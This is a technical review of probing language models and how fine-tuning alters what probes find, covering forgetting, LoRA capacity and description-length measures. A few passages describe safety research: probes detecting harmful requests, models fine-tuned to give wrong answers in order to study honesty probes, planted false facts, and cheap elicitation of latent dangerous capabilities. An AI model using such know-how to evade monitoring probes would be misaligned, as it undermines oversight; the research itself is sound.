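They fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA twice, once with a classifier that read the first token and once with one that read the mean. With the first-token classifier, the entropy of the first token's attention rose sharply in the last three layers. With the mean classifier, it changed little and even fell in the last layer. Earth mover's distance, which measures how much attention has shifted and how far, showed the same contrast.

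This supports the explanation that the first token had begun to collect information from more of the sentence. It doesn't show that the wider attention caused the gain in probe accuracy, because they did not test whether undoing it would remove the gain. If the explanation is right, the first token's vector gained usable information about word order, but most of that information was already available in the other tokens' vectors.

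To study the losses, they connected each fine-tuned encoder to its original output layer and measured its perplexity when predicting masked words in Wikipedia text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average cross-entropy in bits, so a higher value means worse predictions. It rose during fine-tuning in both BERT and RoBERTa, and more with SST-2 than with CoLA. Replacing the last fine-tuned layers with pretrained ones showed that changes to the last layers caused most of the increase.

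The larger rise in perplexity for SST-2 suggests that fine-tuning on it changed the vectors more, which fits the larger drops in probe accuracy. But pretraining had fitted the output layer to the old vectors, so that layer would predict badly even if fine-tuning had kept all the linguistic information and only rearranged it. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity cannot show whether the encoding of linguistic knowledge got better or worse.

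### The argument about changes in accuracy

Their argument has three premises:

1. Fine-tuning changes the accuracy of linear probes in both directions, by amounts that vary with the encoder, the fine-tuning task and the probed property.
2. Changed attention, together with the choice of which vectors to read, can explain a gain without any new linguistic knowledge.
3. A drop shows that a property has become harder to separate linearly, but the information may still be there in another form.

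Therefore a change in accuracy alone does not show that an encoder has gained or lost knowledge. The second premise has more evidence behind it. For the third, Mosbach and colleagues point out a possibility but do not demonstrate a case.

The study used only linear probes and never trained an encoder on the probed property itself, so its results are not evidence that fine-tuned probes are better.

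Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, found that another kind of gain was mostly superficial. They fine-tuned five encoders on paraphrases or sentiment and checked whether similarity between the vectors of two-word phrases matched human judgments. The match was usually slightly better than before, but most of the improvement vanished when they kept only pairs with the same words in reverse order, such as "law school" and "school law". The main exception was BERT fine-tuned on sentiment. Its best correlation with human judgments rose from about 0.2 to 0.39, with a sudden peak at the first token in layer 4.

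### Small changes in one study, large ones in another

Other researchers had found much less forgetting. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, on dependency parsing and on MNLI, a much larger dataset of the same kind as RTE. They then froze the encoders and trained small neural networks to label words and phrases. The table below gives some of their F1 scores (out of 100) for pretrained BERT and the changes after fine-tuning. The last column gives the change when the probe uses only BERT's context-free embedding layer.

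| Property | Pretrained | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing | Context-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −8.99 |
| Phrase type | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −24.13 |
| Semantic role | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −13.57 |
| Relation between nouns | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −20.68 |

Merchant and colleagues describe these effects as comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, which was ±0.7. Many of them are, but changes such as −2.90 and +4.35 are larger. Their broader conclusion that fine-tuning did not cause catastrophic forgetting still holds, because even the worst losses were about a fifth of the loss from removing context.

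They also compared the encoders without a probe. For 5,000 tokens, they calculated the similarity between every pair of vectors within the original encoder and within the fine-tuned one, then correlated the two sets of similarities. Rotating all the vectors together would not affect this score. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the second-to-last layer still had a correlation of 0.84 with the original. Fine-tuning on SQuAD changed the vectors little up to layer 7, while fine-tuning on parsing changed them from layer 4 or 5 onwards.

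The vectors changed much more on text from the fine-tuning dataset than on Wikipedia sentences. A probe that uses ordinary text may therefore underestimate how much fine-tuning changed the encoder's vectors for film reviews or exam questions.

Mosbach and colleagues cite the +4.35 for phrase type as an example of a gain others had attributed to better linguistic knowledge. That attribution is plausible here because parsing and phrase type are closely related, and a second probe, which tests whether distances between word vectors match distances in the grammatical tree, also improved from layer 5.

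The two studies don't contradict each other. A small neural network can compensate for some loss of linear separability, and labelling a word from its own vector is a different task from detecting a swap somewhere in a sentence.

The amount of fine-tuning matters as well. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, trained linear probes on BERT after fine-tuning it on whole datasets or on samples of 7,000, 2,500 and 1,000 examples. Pretrained BERT scored 83.23% on bigram-shift at its last layer, and fine-tuning changed that score by these amounts:

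| Fine-tuning task | Full dataset | 7,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (8,500 examples) | +6.22 | +6.09 | +5.56 | +4.85 |
| SST-2 (67,000) | −5.77 | −4.87 | −3.40 | −3.20 |
| QQP (364,000) | −29.12 | −5.70 | −1.81 | −3.00 |
| MNLI (393,000) | −19.52 | −8.84 | −6.44 | −3.14 |

When the encoder was fine-tuned on all of QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the probe got 54.1%, little better than chance. With fine-tuning on only 7,000 examples, it got 77.5%.

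A larger dataset has more varied examples, but it also leads to more weight updates. To separate these effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned on all of QQP once and repeated the smaller samples until the number of updates was the same. The probe then scored 73.3% with the full dataset, 73.2% with 7,000 examples and 75.1% with 2,500. The number of updates therefore explains nearly all of the difference.

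They go too far in suggesting that encoders fine-tuned on equal amounts of data encode similar linguistic knowledge whatever the task. At 7,000 examples, the probe was 15 points more accurate after fine-tuning on CoLA than on MNLI. In the RoBERTa results of Mosbach and colleagues, fine-tuning on SQuAD involved about four times as many updates as on SST-2 but lowered the probe's accuracy less. A fair comparison of fine-tuning tasks requires equal numbers of updates, but the task itself also affects what the probe finds.

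### Labels that stay separable but move closer together

A probe's accuracy can drop even when a property remains linearly separable. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) grouped labelled vectors into non-overlapping clusters that each contain only one label. A linear classifier can separate the labels if there are as many clusters as labels, but if some labels need several clusters, the boundaries must be nonlinear.

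Fine-tuning the smallest BERT tested to label grammatical dependencies reduced the number of clusters formed by its vectors for those dependencies from 653 to 46, one per label. In the standard 12-layer BERT, the labels for most tasks were already separable before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning moved their clusters further apart.

They then fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on one task and probed it for another, the meaning that a preposition expresses in its sentence. Their probes were neural networks with two hidden layers, not linear probes. For each of the 40 meanings, they measured the distance to the nearest other cluster:

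| Fine-tuning task | Meanings that moved further apart | Average change in distance | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 87.75 |
| Preposition meaning | 40 | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| Preposition role (a related task) | 27 | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| Part of speech | 0 | −1.68 | 83.24 |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same tag, so fine-tuning on it brings their vectors closer together. The 40 meanings remained linearly separable, but the gaps between them shrank and accuracy fell by 4.5 points. With narrower gaps, a boundary that fits the training examples is more likely to put a new example on the wrong side.

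Zhou and Srikumar say that fine-tuning can add or remove information by adjusting these distances. "Remove" seems too strong when a linear classifier can still separate the labels. Separability in a sample is a weak test, though, because in 768 dimensions a linear boundary can separate many arbitrary groupings of a small number of points. Even so, the experiment shows how accuracy could drop without erased information or curved boundaries.

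### Which measures could distinguish loss from rearrangement

Mosbach and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning had removed the linguistic information or only made it unreadable to a linear probe. Mutual information is unlikely to settle this, because it stays the same as long as different sentences still get different vectors, so the question has to be what a limited probe can recover.

A nonlinear probe can be trained on the same vectors before and after fine-tuning. If the linear probe's accuracy falls but the nonlinear probe's does not, the information has changed form. Voita and Titov's description length is a more gradual measure because it also counts the effort a probe needs. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports both accuracy and online codelength for its probes. However, these probes are linear, so a longer code, like a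 drop in accuracy, could mean either that the information was lost or that it changed form.

A probe trained before fine-tuning can also be reused afterwards. If it fails but a newly trained probe succeeds, the information is still present but encoded differently. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) made this comparison using MLP probes for the kinds of thing a word can refer to. Fine-tuning BERT to recognise paraphrases affected the top layers most. It affected the old probes more than the new ones, and most of the original information remained available.

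Linear probes trained on a base model can still work well on its successors, even when the vectors have moved a lot. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on another model's written reasoning. The direction between the average vectors for safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

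Geometry explains part of this. After a rotation of 35 degrees, the old direction still captures cos 35°, or 82%, of the distance between the two averages. The actual figures for the reasoning models were higher, at 88–98%. A linear probe can therefore keep working after a large change in the vectors. However, these probes partly detected alarming wording, and on a separate set of prompts they flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

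When an old probe does fail, the cause may be as trivial as a longer prompt. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) studied models adapted with learned prompts. Probes trained under the original prompt had F1 scores of 0.77–0.83 under that prompt and 0.16–0.73 under the learned ones. Padding the original prompt to the same length lowered the scores by a similar amount, so the failures are not evidence of anything specific to the adaptation.

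In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can suppress a behaviour well before it removes the representation behind it. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these expansions. The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. But when a deleted expansion appeared in the input, the models still gave it almost the same vector as its permitted equivalents. The vectors diverged only after orders of magnitude more updates, and a linear probe showed the same delay.

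They explain the two timescales with the learning rate η, the approximate size of each update. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of about ηt after t updates. If the updates are random, they partly cancel and the distance is about η√t. Moving a distance D therefore takes

t ≈ D/η with consistent updates, and t ≈ (D/η)² with random ones

Halving the learning rate should double the time in the first case and quadruple it in the second. The outputs followed the first formula and the representations followed the second, so the slow loss looks like accumulated noise. This may partly explain why the number of updates mattered so much in Mehrafarin and colleagues' experiments, though nobody has tested the formulas on their BERT models.

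Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 updates, but its representations of French deteriorated only after about 100. The model recovered French immediately if they reintroduced it before that point, but relearned it much more slowly if they reintroduced it later. Relearning speed is therefore another way to tell whether knowledge is suppressed or lost.

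Mehrafarin and colleagues similarly fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and then on CoLA. The probes scored about as well as they did after fine-tuning on CoLA alone. This is weaker evidence that the information survived fine-tuning on SST-2, because CoLA is about grammar and could have taught the encoder about word order again.

### When a probe detects the fine-tuning

A different problem arises when researchers use fine-tuning to create the two classes that a probe has to separate. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune two versions of each of five language models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes separated the "honest" version's activations from the "dishonest" version's with AUROCs of 0.9997 or more. On the original models, the best AUROCs for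 separating honest from dishonest examples were between 0.72 and 0.84.

As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes distinguished these copies with AUROCs of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. In an early version of this test, near-identical vectors appeared in both the training and test data, but the result held after Zolfaghari fixed the leak.

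The near-perfect score for honesty is weak evidence that the probe found anything about honesty, because in this design each label also corresponds to a different model. Two models with different weights produce slightly different vectors for the same text, and with thousands of dimensions, a probe can identify the model from a small, consistent difference.

Zolfaghari argues that this "fingerprint" is largely separate from the honesty signal, because the direction that separates two randomly trained copies is almost perpendicular to the one that separates the honest and dishonest versions. The average cosine between them was below 0.05 for every model. But each pair of fine-tuned models could have its own fingerprint, so the two directions could differ this much even if neither has anything to do with honesty. A stronger test would be to train the probe on several honest–dishonest pairs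 and apply it to a new pair from separate fine-tuning runs.

The honesty direction's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on phrasing. However, the fine-tuned versions in this test may have had different LoRA settings from the main ones, so the rewording may not be the only cause of the drop.

The fingerprint doesn't affect the accuracy changes that Mosbach and colleagues measured, because each of their probes classified sentences as intact or damaged using vectors from a single encoder. If fine-tuning shifts all of an encoder's vectors by the same amount, the probe's constants b can offset the shift, and the shift doesn't help distinguish damaged sentences from intact ones.

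Fine-tuning can also leave a trace of its subject matter in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the average difference in activations corresponded to words such as "culinary". Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this trace, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended facts less well. A probe that works on narrowly fine-tuned test models may therefore rely on a trace that is much weaker in models with more varied training.

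## Fine-tuning the encoder as a way of probing it

Mosbach and colleagues froze their fine-tuned encoders before probing them. Researchers who use fine-tuning as a probe instead train the encoder on the probed property and treat the resulting score as the measurement.

### What changes when training reaches the encoder

Each correction for a wrong label now changes the vectors as well as W and b. By the end of training, the classifier is using vectors that the original encoder did not produce.

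In the exclusive-or example, a linear probe extracts no information about a xor b from the plain pair (a, b). But if a small trainable network sits beneath the probe, training can turn the plain pair into the recoded pair (a xor b, b), from which the probe extracts the full bit. The probe then scores perfectly, even though the original representation had no linearly usable information about the label.

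Fine-tuning also gives the probe far more capacity. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces this by leaving each original weight matrix W fixed and training a small correction to it:

W + (a/r) BA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The rank r is small and a is a fixed scale, so training adjusts only r(d_in + d_out) numbers. One 1,536 × 1,536 matrix in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B has 2.36 million weights, but a rank-1 adapter for it has 3,072. For the whole model, the counts are:

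| What training adjusts | Trainable weights |
|---|---|
| Linear probe with two labels | 3,074 |
| Rank-1 LoRA on every linear layer | 1.15 million |
| Rank-16 LoRA on every linear layer | 18.5 million |
| The full model | 1.54 billion |

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much information such adapters can store. They trained the adapters on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a model can predict the 704 bits in each sequence only by memorising them. The rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B stored about 2 bits per trainable weight, or 2.3 million bits in total, and the amount was still rising when training stopped. A probing dataset with 20,000 yes-or-no labels contains at most 20,000 bits, so even this adapter, the smallest in the table, could store more than 100 times as much information as the labels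 contain.

### What a high score shows

A score after fine-tuning reflects what the encoder can learn from its pretrained starting point. Mao and colleagues call a general version of this *reachability*, the best average performance that any allowed training procedure can achieve within a fixed budget. They compared two checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the open language model OLMo that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best from the other 55%. The starting weights differed in a way that the initial scores didn't measure.

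A high score may have little to do with pretraining, though, because even a network that starts with random weights can learn many tasks if training can change all its weights. Repeating the same training from random weights would show how much pretraining helped, but pretraining might have helped only by making the property quick to learn.

A low score is also hard to interpret, since fine-tuning can fail because of a poor learning rate or too few examples.

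### Are linear probing and fine-tuning the same measurement?

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, argue that linear probing and fine-tuning are equivalent. They start from a formula by Donsker and Varadhan. Let T be any function that gives a score to a label y paired with a vector h. Then

I(Y; H) ≥ E_real[T(y, h)] − log E_random[exp T(y, h)]

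The first average is over labels paired with their own vectors, and the second is over labels and vectors paired at random. A better T gives a tighter bound.

A linear probe on layer i supplies one such T, the score that its linear map gives to each label. Passing h through the network's remaining layers, adding a linear map at the end, and training the whole stack gives another. Both methods give a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and layer i. Choi and colleagues conclude that they differ only in how close their bounds are to the true value.

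The argument works because Choi and colleagues fine-tune only the layers above the probed one, so the representation at layer i never changes. In this report's terms, the trained layers are a large probe, initialized with pretrained weights, on a frozen encoder. If training also changed layer i or any layer below it, the formula would give a bound for the new vectors instead of the original ones.

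The data-processing inequality partly justifies applying the fine-tuned score to the original vectors. If those vectors identify the input, no retrained vectors can contain more information about the label, so the score is a valid lower bound on the label information in the original vectors. But the bound is equally valid for any other encoder that gives each input its own vectors, so this justification has the same drawback as the argument for using the strongest probe.

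In practice the two methods gave different estimates when Choi and colleagues tested XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers, on recordings of 76 words. Their estimates of mutual information were lowest with a linear probe, higher with an MLP and highest with fine-tuning. The linear estimate peaked in the middle layers, while the fine-tuned estimate dropped steeply near the top, where few layers remained to train. From these differences, Choi and colleagues infer that the later layers keep information about words in a nonlinear form.

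They also propose judging a representation by its margin. For two equally common labels that a linear probe can separate, they prove that the probe's estimate is off by less than e^−d, where d is the gap between the scores it gives to the two classes. But doubling the probe's weights doubles d, so large enough weights make this error arbitrarily small for any linearly separable labels. The margin matters only when something limits the weights, or when there are so few examples that a narrow gap leads to mistakes on new ones.

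### Forecasting fine-tuned performance from frozen probes

If the two methods measure related things, scores from probes on a frozen encoder should predict how well that encoder does after fine-tuning. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) tested this on five pretrained encoders, including RoBERTa and ALBERT, and on 20 damaged copies made by training four of the five further on scrambled text. The researchers probed all 12 layers of each encoder for seven properties, such as tense and swapped words. They also fine-tuned each encoder on six tasks, including CoLA, SST-2 and RTE, and used linear regression to predict fine-tuned accuracy from probe scores.

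With the best three probe scores for each task as inputs, the prediction error was 42% to 81% lower than with random numbers, and 66% lower on average. Using all 12 layers' scores for a single property gave average reductions of 38% to 43%. For RTE, however, the scores for one of these properties, whether the subject is singular or plural, gave predictions 20% worse than random numbers did.

The figures for three scores are probably too optimistic. The researchers tried all 95,284 ways of choosing three from the 84 combinations of property and layer, fitted each to only 25 encoders, and reported the best. Cross-validation doesn't correct for this if the same results are used to pick the best choice. Most of the encoders were also damaged copies, and training on scrambled text could easily lower both kinds of score. The study is therefore better evidence that probes can detect a damaged encoder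 than that they can rank undamaged ones.

The most accurate probes were not always the most useful for prediction. Choosing the most accurate of seven classifiers for each property and layer reduced the error by 67% on average, but always using a small MLP with 20 hidden units reduced it by 70%.

### LoRA probes against linear probes

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* compares frozen and fine-tuned probes directly. The researchers wanted to know, partway through a model's pretraining, which problems it could solve, without waiting for it to write out its answers. They trained probes on a checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B to predict its success rate on each problem. Besides linear and LoRA probes, they tried a "submodel" probe, a small separate transformer that reads the frozen model's activations at every layer. The AUROCs were:

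| Problems | Linear | LoRA | Submodel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.602 | 0.552 | 0.674 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.504 | 0.674 | 0.783 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.471 | 0.698 | 0.778 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.731 | 0.773 | 0.801 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.597 | 0.657 | 0.916 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.582 | 0.703 | 0.782 |
| Average | 0.581 | 0.676 | 0.789 |

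LoRA beats the linear probe on every set except MMLU, and the submodel does better still without changing any of OLMo's weights. So the model doesn't have to change before a probe can predict its success well. The original activations already contained the signal, but a linear probe was too simple to extract it. The HumanEval figures deserve less weight than the rest because that set had only 100 training problems and 64 test problems.

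The LoRA probes also transferred poorly to later checkpoints. One trained on the checkpoint at 200,000 steps had an AUROC of 0.674 there and 0.568 on the final checkpoint, while the submodel probe's AUROC fell only from 0.764 to 0.751. The researchers attribute this to the fact that an adapter is a correction to particular weights, and pretraining keeps changing those weights. A LoRA probe's score therefore depends on how well the adapter fits one version of the model, as well as on what the model represents.

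The gain from LoRA was only 0.03 for the hallucination detector that Obeso and colleagues built for Llama 3.3 70B. To limit changes to the model, they minimised

(1 − λ) × detection loss + λ × regularisation loss

They usually set λ to 0.01 and used ordinary next-word prediction as the regularisation loss. Alternatively, they penalised divergence between the adapted and original models' next-word probabilities. Both options constrain the model's outputs, but the activations can still change a lot while the outputs stay much the same. The penalty therefore protects people who use the model but doesn't make the detector measure the original activations.

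Part of the gain could also come from learning the labeller's mistakes. A language model with web search labelled the training data. In a test with planted errors, it missed 19% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct names and dates. If such mistakes follow a pattern, a more flexible detector can learn it.

### Could a small adapter have learned the task by itself?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, test whether a language model has computed the answer to a puzzle before it generates any text. Their method, V-probing (unrelated to V-information), keeps the model almost entirely frozen. A linear probe reads the final vector, but its prediction also has to depend on the question, such as whether Alice lives in House 1. They therefore mark the question with new special tokens, and train those tokens' vectors and a rank-4 LoRA adapter on the embedding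 layer along with the probe. All the other layers stay fixed.

To show that these extra weights could not have solved the puzzles by themselves, they offer a capacity argument:

1. Suppose the model's existing weights contain nothing relevant, so that the N yes-or-no labels are, in effect, fair coin flips. The labels then contain N bits.
2. Suppose the trainable weights can store at most P bits. The probe's predictions then share at most P bits with the labels, which leaves at least N − P bits of uncertainty.
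3. With an average accuracy of A, the uncertainty left is at most N times the entropy of an A-to-(1 − A) split. That entropy must therefore be at least 1 − P/N, so A can't be far from one half when P/N is small.

A standard inequality turns this into an explicit limit on accuracy on the training data:

expected accuracy ≤ ½ + √(0.35 × P/N)

A probe that could store 200 bits would correctly predict at most 56% of 20,000 random labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that if a probe's training accuracy is high, the model's existing weights must contain a good deal of information about the labels.

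The mathematics is sound, but the limit exceeds 100% once P is more than about 0.72N, and V-probing may well be past that point. In Qwen2.5-7B, the main model tested, each vector has 3,584 numbers. The probe, three special tokens and the part of the adapter shared by all words together have about 32,000 weights. At the 2 bits per weight that Tan and colleagues found for rank-1 adapters on a related model, these weights could store 64,000 bits, more than three times the number of labels in the largest training sets (20,000). But storage per weight varies a lot with where the weights are. Tan and colleagues found only 0.19 bits per weight when they trained just a set of extra input vectors, which resemble the special tokens here. At that rate, the limit would be about 83%.

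A deeper problem with the inference is that the trainable weights may have learned a rule. Accuracy on held-out puzzles already rules out pure memorising, but a rule can take very few bits however many labels it explains. The capacity argument excludes a learned rule only by assuming that the labels are random.

The control experiment is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues ran V-probing on the same model with random weights. On yes-or-no logic puzzles of three difficulties, the pretrained model reached 60%, 64% and 81%, while the random one stayed between 51% and 54%. They say the random model never does better than always guessing the most common answer, but on one set of multiple-choice syllogisms it reached 35%, 55% and 57%, against 25% for guessing. The two higher scores are for versions without irrelevant premises, where a "not" or a "there exists" among the premises reveals the form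 of the conclusion, so a probe may not need to follow the chain of reasoning. The pretrained model's perfect scores on the same versions might partly reflect this shortcut.

A random-weights control can also fail because the random model's output layer is too weak to produce confident predictions. This happened when Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a random model. The adapter stored only 0.71 bits per weight, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained model, but it stored 3.23 on the random model once they added one trainable number to scale the outputs. V-probing trains its own output layer, which should avoid this problem.

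### Excess description length

A capacity limit says how much an adapter could have learned. *Excess description length* (EDL), which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* introduces, estimates how much it did learn. It starts from the online code, in which a model encodes each label before training on it. After training ends, the researcher measures the final model's average loss on new examples and subtracts what n labels would cost at that rate:

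EDL = online codelength − n × final test loss

Unlike surplus description length, EDL needs only the losses from the first pass through the data and one held-out test.

Suppose three models each start at chance and train on six yes-or-no labels. Model A already has most of the skill, model B has to learn it, and model C receives random labels.

| Model | Bits for each label in turn | Codelength | 6 × test loss | EDL |
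|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| B | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| C | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

A and B end up equally good, but B absorbed more than three times as much from its examples. C absorbed nothing that helps with new labels, even if it memorised all six labels through repeated training. Voita and Titov's subtraction uses the final loss on the *training* labels, so it would give 6 bits for a perfect memoriser. C's EDL is zero because the labels are random for each example. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are fixed for each word, even in new text, so learning them would give a positive EDL.

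EDL can also be negative. If memorising made C confidently wrong about new examples, its test loss might rise to 1.5 bits, which would make its EDL −3. The proof that EDL is non-negative on average assumes that no training step is expected to increase the loss on new examples.

In another toy model, a single example can be enough. A learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, so its uncertainty about the rule is 10 bits. An example that fits only one of them removes that uncertainty, and the learner can then predict everything that follows. A pretrained language model may be in a similar position. It could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", with "2 × 2" or with "A simple addition problem", and one demonstration shows which kind of answer the trainer wants.

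The paper overstates this point for yes-or-no labels. It claims that the mutual information between a label and the rule can be larger than the label's entropy, which is impossible. A yes-or-no label provides at most 1 bit on average, and it provides 10 bits only when its probability was 1 in 1,024. The conclusion about language models still holds because a demonstration is usually a whole answer, with enough tokens to provide many bits.

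### Eliciting a capability or teaching it

EDL was defined to tell whether fine-tuning *elicits* a capability the model already has or *teaches* it a new one. This matters for safety because someone with few resources could elicit a dangerous latent capability.

EDL should grow differently with dataset size in elicitation and in teaching. In elicitation, the first few examples produce most of the improvement, so EDL per example falls from the start. In teaching, EDL per example may rise at first. If a task needs ten separate facts and each example covers one at random, a learner needs 29 examples on average to see them all, and its test loss stays fairly high until it has seen most of them. Learning the answer format can obscure this difference, so the paper advises scoring only the answer tokens.

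The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Often a few bits from one example were enough to achieve a large part of a model's best performance. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, among others. In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers first taught a model multiplication in one notation. A related task that had looked like teaching then began to look like elicitation, and the information it needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero.

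They also found that LoRA starts to do worse than full fine-tuning once EDL passes a threshold, which was above 1 bit per trainable weight for teaching and about 0.01 to 0.1 for elicitation. The teaching threshold is plausible as a storage limit, since Tan and colleagues found that adapters can hold 2 to 3.4 bits per weight. The elicitation threshold is far below that, so a lack of storage can't explain it, and the EDL paper leaves the reason open.

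EDL alone can't show which case applies. Random labels also give a low EDL, so researchers have to compare it with how much performance improved. Even a low EDL with a large improvement might only mean that the task follows a short rule, which any model would learn quickly. Like any online codelength, EDL depends on the training procedure, and it assumes that the training and test examples come from the same distribution. Above all, EDL measures what the model absorbed during training, and the paper explicitly excludes "representation-level information" from what EDL means. A low EDL for part of speech would suggest that BERT needed to learn little to tag words, but it wouldn't show which layer's vectors separate nouns from verbs, or whether any did before fine-tuning.

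Studies that restrict the number of trainable weights give a simpler argument for elicitation. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred 32-bit weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, so any other information needed for the improvement must already have been in the fixed weights. Part of the gap may come from answer format, which takes few bits to specify.

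*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were enough to bring out much better reasoning in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out solutions fell. EDL is calculated entirely from losses, so a model that learns to imitate the style of the solutions would have a positive EDL even if it solved no more problems than before.

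Mao and colleagues try to remove the answers from training. They reward a model's attempts at problems at random, so the rewards contain no information about which attempts were correct. Any improvement must then come from the starting weights, the wording of the problems and the training process. This addresses Hewitt and Liang's worry about what a probe learns from its labels.

They tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B on synthetic arithmetic problems. Starting from the checkpoint at the end of the main pretraining stage, training with rewards for correct answers raised accuracy by 79.5 percentage points on average, from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. Starting from a checkpoint early in the next stage, which used more carefully selected data, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points on average, from 13.5%.

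Random rewards give erratic results, however. Four of the eight runs produced most of that 26.8-point gain, reaching 59% to 77.5%. Across the twelve checkpoints from the later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. Mao and colleagues also plot the best run at each checkpoint, but picking that run requires the correct answers, while averaging the runs does not.

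## Whether the network uses what a probe can decode

Fine-tuning tests what a network could learn to do, not whether it already uses a piece of information. An ordinary probe can't test that either, as two toy networks show. Both compute the vector (a, b, c), where a and b are independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and c is a copy of a. The first network outputs the vector's first entry, a. The second passes a and b through a hidden layer and outputs a xor b.

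A linear probe recovers b perfectly from these vectors. Flipping b in the vector always changes the second network's output but never the first's. The probe gets the same vectors and labels for both networks, so its accuracy, selectivity, codelength and V-information are also the same. No score calculated only from pairs of vectors and labels can show whether a network uses b, because the pairs don't include how the network computes its output from the vector.

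Taking the labels from the network's own output doesn't solve the problem. The copy c predicts the first network's output perfectly, but changing c has no effect because that network reads only a.

The second network also uses a xor b, which a linear probe can't extract, as in the earlier exclusive-or example. A probe built on the architectural bottleneck principle, with a hidden layer like the network's own, would recover a xor b equally well from both networks, even though the first doesn't use it.

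### Properties that the training task did not require

Real networks also keep information that their training gave them no reason to keep. The researchers behind *Probing the Probing Paradigm* trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was then no help in deciding which pairs followed. They trained comparison encoders on equally many unrestricted pairs, froze all the encoders, and trained MLP probes to tell past from present. They repeated this with pairs whose subjects, or objects, were all singular. For an LSTM encoder that averages its vectors over the sentence, the probes' accuracies were:

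| Property | Training pairs | Unrestricted (%) | Property held constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 69,652 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 102,452 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 43,178 | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Chance accuracy is 50%. Across all four encoders, holding a property constant never lowered accuracy by more than 2.6 points. The probe can't have achieved these scores by memorising words, because the words that reveal each property differed between its training and test sentences.

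Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. With the full training set, replacing these with random vectors lowered the same encoder's tense accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random vectors, accuracy was about the same whether tense had varied in the training data (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

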